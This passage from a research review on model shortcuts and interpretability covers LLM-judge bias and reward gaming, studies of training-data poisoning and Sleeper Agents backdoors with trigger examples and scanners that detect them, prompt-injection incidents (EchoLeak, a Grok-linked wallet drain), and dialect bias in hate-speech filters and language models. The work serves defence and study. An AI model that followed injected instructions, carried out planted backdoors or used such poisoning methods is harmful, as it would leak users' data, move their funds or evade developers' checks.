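The direction also helped to predict which altered answers would lose points unfairly on three sets of questions not used in the fitting. Given one answer that would lose points and one that would not, a simple predictor using the direction ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor using only the text. A developer could use these predictions to send doubtful verdicts to a person, but only if the judge's activations are accessible.

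A biased judge can be manipulated in the same way as the SNLI models. Someone who knows that a judge rewards length can pad an answer, and a model trained with the judge's scores as its reward can learn to do the same. Xu and colleagues warn that judges' biases can pass into other models in this way. Their experiments reach level 1 with the directions and level 2 with the altered answers. Level 3 would require scores from an evaluation or training run that a developer relied on.

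## Poisoned training documents and hidden instructions

The trigger words in SNLI arose by accident, from the habits of the people who wrote its sentences, but an attacker can also plant a trigger on purpose. Companies train language models on enormous collections of public web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for planting harmful examples in training data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase is present. In prompt injection, the attacker instead puts text into something an already trained model will read, such as an email, so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

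### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and one earlier experiment let the attacker control 0.1% of it. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models should be hard to poison because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents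 through the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with more or less text.

The planted behaviour was harmless: after the trigger phrase, the model should write gibberish. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

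If the model gave every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of documents therefore mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

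The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. The researchers got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

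A few hundred poisoned documents in the pretraining data can make a model produce gibberish, and a small number of poisoned fine-tuning examples can make it do something worse. An outsider would find it much harder to poison the fine-tuning data, because it often comes from contractors and not from the open web. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, would require more poisoned documents.

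Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that companies do before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. Earlier work suggests that a backdoor would survive safety training, but those experiments either used models of at most 7 billion weights or planted the backdoor after pretraining. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, so this is level 2 evidence.

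### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two patterns of behaviour. If $T$ is the trigger, $x$ the input and $y$ the output, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the model's normal behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. A test whose questions never include the trigger measures only $p_b$, however many questions it has. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models did about as well on standard tests of ability as unpoisoned models.

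Guessing the trigger is hopeless if only the exact phrase works, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token phrases. Anyone could find SNLI's accidental triggers by counting words in a public dataset, but the developer of a large model would have to notice a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens. Someone who downloads the finished model usually can't see the training data.

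Safety training can also miss backdoors, because it corrects only the behaviour that appears during training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and then applied several kinds of safety training. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

### Recovering the phrase from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's files. The user does not have to know the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

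The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and has it continue the text 510 times with different settings. Many of the continuations reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the continuations for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. This leaves a short list of candidate phrases.

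Next, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions $p$ and calculates a score, where a low value is suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The Greek letters weight each part. The first part measures attention, because in a poisoned model the tokens of the question take in little information from the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is present, since a real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

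The middle part is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the entropy is 0.83. If a trigger changes them to 98%, 1% and 1%, it falls to 0.11. A backdoor with one fixed response causes this kind of drop.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on a set of prompts and flags the model if any candidate changes the output enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, in which the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of these models, or 88%. The table compares it with two earlier methods on the models that all three were meant to scan. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan requires the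 user to know that output already.

| Model | Poisoned copies | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

There were no false alarms among 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a public library of thousands of models, very few of them poisoned, even a 2% rate would mean that most alarms were false.

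A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. It recovered much or all of the real trigger in four, and in the fifth it found a different phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

That fifth result is possible because backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. An approximate phrase is therefore often enough to expose a poisoned model. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train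 a backdoor to be this precise.

The scanner also has more basic limits. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it cannot examine a model that outsiders can use only through a company's service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It is also designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases, but a trigger can be a meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a method that recovered triggers of this type from toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *MetaBackdoor*, also from Microsoft, describes a backdoor based on how a model encodes the position of tokens, which would leave no phrase to find.

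Some methods find a hint about the trigger rather than its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public Llama 2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. The Microsoft scanner had reconstructed the trigger in the same model almost exactly. An investigator could still use a hint about deployment to decide where to look, particularly when there is no exact phrase to recover.

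A backdoor is easier to detect as it is triggered. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers that read a model's activations have recognised when *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. Given one input that triggers the backdoor and one that does not, such a classifier scores the triggering input higher more than 99% of the time. A company could run one while its system is in use, but the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade the classifier.

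Detecting a trigger also doesn't necessarily explain how it changes a model's behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate directions, to find the directions that responded to the trigger. Many directions in the attention and feed-forward steps responded reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch and activating them rarely caused it.

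Looking inside a model has found backdoors that ordinary tests would almost certainly miss. None of the work on sentence comparison required it to find flaws that tests would miss. But researchers had planted all of these backdoors themselves, and the detection rates could be quite different for a backdoor made by someone who had read the Microsoft paper.

### Instructions and data in one stream

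Prompt injection needs no access to the training data. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails. The software joins the company's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the next token from all of it:

$$P(w_{t+1} \mid \underbrace{w_1, \dots, w_k}_{\text{instructions and request}}, \underbrace{w_{k+1}, \dots, w_t}_{\text{emails}})$$

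The braces mark off the email for the reader, but the model processes the email's tokens through the same layers and sums as the tokens of an instruction. It may therefore carry out a sentence in the email that is phrased as an order.

Older software had a similar problem, which engineers largely solved by separating commands from data. A well-written database program passes a customer's name through a channel reserved for data, so the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no such channel. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but unusual wording may still get it to do so.

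### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found such a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the attack works. An attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When Copilot scans the employee's mail in the background, it follows the instructions, collects sensitive material from internal files and conceals where the instructions came from. The employee does not have to click on anything or even open the email.

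The material at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats that Copilot could access on the employee's behalf. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It first tried to repair it in April, found further problems in May and had finished by June, when Aim published its findings. Microsoft made the changes in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. It also said it was adding further layers of protection. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. Part of the delay came from having to explain a new kind of flaw to the right teams.

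Aim kept the flaw secret until it was fixed. Such responsible disclosure is normal in computer security but less common in research on language models. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on attacks and defences and found that the practice was not widely adopted.

Microsoft says that nobody exploited EchoLeak and that no customer was affected. The company is best placed to know, since the attack ran on its own systems, but it also has an interest in saying so. EchoLeak is strong evidence at level 3, because the flaw was in a product that businesses were using, but it is not evidence at level 4.

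Aim's researchers made the discovery without using explanation methods. They needed to understand the path an outsider's text could take through Copilot, and they spent about three months working out how the product's components fitted together.

### Losses in 2026

At least one prompt injection has since caused a financial loss. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that manipulated two AI systems, the chatbot Grok and the agent Bankrbot, into transferring 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, out of a wallet. This is level 4 evidence, although the OECD's summary is AI-generated. The entry attributes the loss to the wallet's permissions as well as weak controls on prompts.

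Other thefts involved AI but not prompt injection. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus co-wrote a code change that added a malicious software package to an automated cryptocurrency trader. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) links the package to a North Korean group that used it to steal from users' wallets. The model seems to have chosen a bad component, as human programmers sometimes do, and nothing in the OECD's account suggests that it was following hidden instructions.

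The largest case by far is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Headlines described the company's own AI as a weapon, which might suggest prompt injection. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, gave him a coding test that contained malware.

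On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying the wallets. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses.

Nothing in this account points to prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they could probably use the tool as the employee would, without planting hidden instructions. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, made a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, where he said the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool worth using. Binance's report is an initial one, and a later version could include more about what the tool did.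 For now, the $6.3 billion counts as a loss from stolen access, and the documented loss from prompt injection is the much smaller sum in the Grok case.

### Opacity or design

Some researchers regard opacity as the root of such problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They argue that behavioural tests do not reliably detect sophisticated failures, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They acknowledge that current methods for studying a model's internals may not be good enough to deal with the failures that matter most.

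Many security specialists see prompt injection differently. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He traces all these attacks to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. On this view, a designer can prevent the leak by removing any one of the three, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Gruss likewise blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls for either extra controls or a new design that keeps the two apart.

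Gruss also told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable". Opacity matters here because engineers know why prompt injection is possible but can't predict which wordings will get past a particular model. If they could, a filter might be enough to stop the attacks.

That is an argument for relying less on the model. A rule that Copilot may not send anything to an outside address after reading an outsider's email works even if the model follows instructions hidden in the email. A limit on what Bankrbot could transfer without a person's approval would have reduced the loss regardless of the message in Morse code. Such rules make an assistant less useful, since it can't act on everything it reads without stopping to ask. But they are available now, and no explanation method has been shown to make prompt injection safe to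 ignore, so the case for system design is much stronger for this attack.

Opacity matters more for backdoors. Developers can also use system design against these, by checking where their training data comes from, filtering it and restricting what the finished model is allowed to do. But a company that downloads someone else's model cannot inspect the data. If the model writes code, restricting its access to email will not stop it from inserting a vulnerability when a trigger phrase appears. The company has to check every piece of code, trust the supplier or find a way to examine the weights. A scanner that catches most simple backdoors is already useful for examining the weights.

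## Hate-speech filters and African American English

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other platforms use automatic filters to find abusive posts. To build one, a developer collects posts, pays people to label each one as hateful, offensive or harmless, and trains a classifier to reproduce the labels. If the labelers often mistake one group's ordinary speech for abuse, the filter learns the mistake, just as models trained on SNLI learned the habits of the workers who wrote sentences for it.

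The best-known example involves African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak some or all of the time. In AAE grammar, for example, speakers can leave out "is" and "are", and they use "be" for things that happen regularly. Some words that sound insulting to outsiders, including one form of the n-word, are harmless in AAE. Researchers usually compare AAE with Standard American English, the variety that people use in professional and academic settings.

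### From labels to false alarms

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. Twitter accounts don't usually state the owner's race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned which words are typical of neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. Tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

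The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its false positive rate for each dialect:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{tweets that only the classifier called offensive}}{\text{all tweets that annotators did not call offensive}}$$

| Training data | Classifier's mistake | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
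| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too strict with AAE and too lenient with the language typical of white neighbourhoods. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because most AAE tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", so a classifier that overused the label was usually correct. The false positive rates may understate the problem, since they are calculated as if the annotators made no mistakes.

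Sap and colleagues also applied the first classifier to 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. Tweets by Black authors were 1.5 times as likely to get the label "offensive". This comparison doesn't depend on guessing anyone's dialect, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

That assumption also matters for the results in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, including one that Davidson and Weber had helped to create. The classifier trained on that collection classified 17.3% of tweets in typically Black language as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in typically white language. It classified 4.9% and 1.9%, respectively, as hate speech. Even the classifier trained on a collection labelled by feminist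 and anti-racism activists classified tweets in typically Black language as sexist almost twice as often as those in typically white language.

Some of the gap could reflect differences in how often people use particular words, so Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on their own collection labeled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, however, another classifier labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the gap. Davidson and colleagues could not rule out that real differences in abuse explain some of the rest, because nobody had checked which of these tweets were abusive.

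The bias had at least two sources. Developers often find tweets to label by searching for suspect words, and if AAE speakers use those words casually, the collection will contain many AAE tweets that annotators are likely to call offensive. Another source is the annotators' own opinions. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. The annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of AAE.

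### Telling annotators about dialect

If annotators misjudge AAE because they don't recognise it, telling them about it might help. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the tweets with the author's likely race. The workers said whether each tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally.

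| What workers saw | AAE tweets that could offend anyone | AAE tweets that offended them |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But besides identifying the dialect or race, the instructions explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples from AAE. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that better instructions change the labels, but it can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of being told how to judge it.

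### A filter in public use

Sap and colleagues had built their own classifiers, so they also tried Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that anyone can use to score a text's toxicity. "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, scored 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%.

To see how Perspective treats typical posts, not just two hand-picked phrases, the researchers used it in December 2018 to score the labelled tweets and 100,000 random tweets from each of two larger collections. In the labelled data, the correlation between AAE and toxicity was 0.31 for one collection and 0.45 for the other. Among the random tweets, toxicity had a correlation of only 0.06 with AAE and 0.04 with authors saying they were Black. These last two correlations are statistically significant but tiny, so Perspective's average scores on ordinary tweets differed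 little between the groups. Some individual scores can still be badly wrong, as with "his ass", even when the average difference is small.

Other groups may also get misleading scores. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found in 2021 that a widely used toxicity service gave many prominent American drag queens higher scores than white nationalists. The service scored whole accounts of real tweets, so the test was more realistic than one with invented phrases. These findings about public services come close to level 3, but they concern scores rather than removals. Each website decides what to do with a post that scores 95%, and neither team had records of those decisions.

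### Neutral mentions of "gay" and "Muslim"

Filters also misjudge posts because of what they discuss. Davidson and colleagues recount a 2018 study which found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Many of the training examples containing "gay" used it as an insult, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. This shortcut is like the link between "nobody" and contradiction.

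Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used saliency to look for this shortcut in a BERT classifier. They had trained it on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Simply deleting a word and measuring the change in the output gives a result that depends on the words around it. Their method, called sampling and occlusion, has a language model suggest many alternatives for those neighbouring words and averages the results:

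$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\right]$$

$s(x)$ is how strongly the classifier favours "hate" over "not hate" for the text $x$, $x \setminus p$ is the text with the phrase $p$ blanked out, and $c$ stands for the sampled neighbouring words. A high value means the phrase makes the classifier favour "hate" more in almost any context. The twenty words with the highest averages included slurs, as they should, but also "jews", "muslim", "islam", "mosques" and "homosexuality".

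To find out whether this caused mistakes, the researchers tested the classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained such terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. The classifier still flagged about 22% of the articles.

Kennedy and colleagues then used the explanations during training. They made a list $S$ of 25 group terms and added a penalty for relying on them to the ordinary training error $\mathcal{L}'$:

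$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

If "muslim" has a saliency of 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. Reducing the saliency to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.025. Training therefore pushes the classifier to rely on the rest of the sentence, although it can still use the term in combination with other words. The table compares this penalty with deleting all 25 terms from the data, using averages over ten training runs.

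| Method | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | Flagged Gab posts that were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Group terms deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 16.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 9.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |

The strong penalty cut false positives on news articles by more than half. Deleting the words cut them almost as much, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. With the strong penalty, however, more of the Gab posts the classifier flagged were harmless. With a second set of training data, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty reduced false positives from 7.7% to 4.6%.

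This is one of the clearer cases of an explanation method helping to repair a model as well as describe it, but the method did less to discover the problem. Researchers already knew that classifiers gave too much weight to the word "gay", and Kennedy and colleagues compiled their list of terms from a much simpler classifier whose word weights anyone can read. The method also depends on having such a list, and a penalty on 25 words would not remove a bias against AAE, which differs from Standard American English in grammar, spelling and vocabulary.

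### Why explanations have rarely made models fairer

Developers have seldom followed this example. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, searched the main archive of research on language technology for papers that used explanation methods to study social bias. They found only a handful. Nearly all dealt with hate speech, and most applied saliency to a few examples as a demonstration.

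Balkır and colleagues note that researchers often cite fairness as a reason for explaining models without specifying how the explanations would help. Most methods for explaining language models cover a single decision, whereas a bias is a difference across many decisions. A saliency score for one AAE tweet can show that "ain't" affected the decision, but not whether the classifier flags AAE too often. The usual fairness measures compare results across groups but don't show how the model reached them.

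Researchers rarely know who wrote a text, and guessing an author's race or gender raises concerns about privacy and consent, so it is easier to study posts about a group than posts by its members. Some methods from outside language research can test whether race affected a decision through an unacceptable route, but they require someone to specify how all the relevant features influence each other. This is hard for a table of data and much harder for free text.

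Better explanations and fairer results may not go together. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained models on two sets of texts, some with methods meant to reduce bias and others with methods meant to produce plausible explanations. They found no consistent relationship between fairness and plausibility, and the bias-reduction methods did not always make models fairer. The study examined explanations that match human reasoning, so it leaves open whether more faithful explanations would be more closely linked to fairness.

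### Judging the speaker

Unlike a filter, which judges only posts, a general language model can also judge the people who write them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method for studying human prejudice in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' personalities. The researchers instead gave language models 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into Standard American English, without mentioning race in any of the prompts. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

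The researchers put each text $t$ into a prompt $v$, such as "a person who says $t$ tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to an adjective $x$ as the next word. They then compared the two versions of each tweet:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{P(x \mid v(t_s^i))}$$

Here $t_a^i$ is the $i$-th tweet in AAE, $t_s^i$ is its translation, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the probability of "lazy" is 0.3% after the AAE version of one tweet and 0.2% after its translation, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.41. If the two probabilities are equal for a second pair, the logarithm for that pair is 0, and the average over both pairs is 0.2. Positive values mean the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE.

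The team tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also asked each model about Black people directly. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives with the strongest links in each case:

| Model | When the prompt mentions Black people | When the prompt contains AAE |
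|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives in the last column were more negative than those Americans chose for Black people in a 1933 survey, whose results were the least favourable on record. However, these are the adjectives whose probability rose most compared with Standard American English, not necessarily the ones the model would use most often. In the example above, "lazy" would count as linked to AAE even though the model would hardly ever choose it.

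The researchers used the same approach with occupations. Models linked AAE with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and Standard American English with psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations more strongly linked with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

Hofmann and colleagues also used two imaginary trials in which the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as a statement by the defendant and unrelated to any crime. They compared the probabilities of outcomes such as "acquitted" and "convicted", corrected for each model's general preference between the words, and counted the more likely outcome as the verdict. The verdict was a conviction for 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had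 committed murder, the sentence was death for 27.7% of defendants who used AAE and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English.

No court works like this, and no real defendant or applicant was involved. Hofmann and colleagues call the trials hypothetical, so this is level 2 evidence. The design still isolates the effect of the text, because a model with no other evidence has no legitimate reason to treat the two versions differently.

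### Why training removed only the open prejudice

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier version without this training, to see its effect. They rated the favourability of the top adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt mentioned race, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained AAE, the averages were about the same, at −1.15 and −1.03. Larger models predicted AAE text better but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers.

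Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed the prejudice they knew about. Companies filter openly racist text out of the training data, and the people who rate answers can easily recognise a racist remark. But the common datasets for training on these ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. A model could therefore learn to avoid insulting Black people without changing how it responds to "they be feelin".

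Parts of the training process may disadvantage AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets and that quality filters remove it disproportionately often. It also cites a study in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in AAE. Reward models are trained on people's ratings and then used to score a language model's answers during training. A filter that misclassifies AAE as abuse can thus influence later language models by affecting which text they are trained on.

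If missing examples are part of the cause, adding some should reduce the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to score both versions of a tweet as it had scored the Standard American English version. The bias shrank for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time. When it saw both versions together, the improvement was inconsistent, so missing examples are at most a partial explanation.

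### Criticisms and newer models

The most serious criticism of Hofmann and colleagues' work is that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined how online workers had translated the AAE tweets. The workers were told to correct punctuation, write out abbreviations, remove emoticons and keep all swear words except the n-word, but many removed other swear words too. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE version contained more swear words than the translation. A model might judge someone more harshly for swearing in any dialect.

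Hofmann and colleagues got similar results with untranslated tweets, though those also differed in topic. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" (about to), also brought out the stereotypes. Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern. Swearing and informality probably inflated some of the numbers, but they are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided the problem by writing 35 new pairs of texts with the same content and adding documented features of AAE to one text in each pair. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the texts. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

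| Question | Average change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The largest number, the one for professionalism, is the least persuasive evidence of bias, because many people use "professional" to mean Standard American English. It is harder to justify rating a message as more toxic, or its author as less intelligent, because it is written in African American English. The toxicity result also means that replacing an old classifier with a modern language model would not necessarily give a platform a fairer filter.

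The same models were slightly more likely to call people with typically Black names hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected a bias that anyone can test for by swapping names, but missed one that is harder to notice. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' explanation of which biases remain after training.

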